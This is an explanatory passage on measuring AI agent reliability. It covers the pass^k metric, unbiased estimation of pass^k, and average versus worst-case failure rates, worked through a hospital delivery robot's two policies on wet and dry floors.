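pass^k = Σ_ψ p_test(ψ) (1 − f(ψ))^k

Here ψ is a task, and the attempts are independent.

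| | One attempt | All of eight attempts | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 10% of attempts at every task | 90% | 43% | nearly 100% |
| Always fails the same 10% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Someone who can check the answer and try again should prefer the first agent. A company that wants to handle the same request thousands of times without supervision may prefer the second, since it can find the tasks the agent can't do and give them to a person.

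A high pass^k is not evidence of a good worst case. For eight attempts, it is about 96% for D and 85% for C, because D never fails on dry floors. With two attempts, the formula becomes

pass^2 = (1 − p)² + Var(f)

where p is the average failure probability and Var(f) is the variance of the failure probability across tasks. If two agents have the same average, the one with more concentrated failures therefore has the higher pass^2. The worst case usually favours the other agent.

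Raising an agent's observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, this method gives 0.75^4, or 32%, for four successes in a row. The unbiased estimate is the share of all groups of four attempts that contain only successes, which is 15 of 70, or 21%.

### What the average does better

The share of failures in a random sample of test runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, however few runs there are. The tester doesn't have to find the worst scenarios first or know the best possible result in each.

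The hospital can also compare the average directly with a stated limit on risk. If it tolerates 15 failed deliveries in 1,000, D meets the limit and C doesn't. A worst-case failure rate of 20% can't be compared with that limit without knowing how often the worst case occurs, which requires p_test. Choosing C over D means accepting about ten more failures in every 1,000 deliveries. If all failures do the same harm and any ward might suffer them, the hospital seems to gain nothing in return, provided it is confident about the share of wet floors.

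If it matters who suffers the failures, the hospital can calculate a separate average for each ward. D's failure probability is 20% in the ward beside the kitchens, so a limit of 5% per ward would rule it out. Each average has its own test distribution and can be estimated without bias, but each ward needs enough test runs of its own. This seems better than using the worst case over every imaginable scenario, because the hospital can explain why it included each ward.

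If the robot can detect a wet floor before driving onto it, the hospital can use both policies, with D on dry floors and C on wet ones. The combined policy fails in 2% of wet runs and no dry ones, so its failure probability is 0.1% on average and 2% in the worst case.
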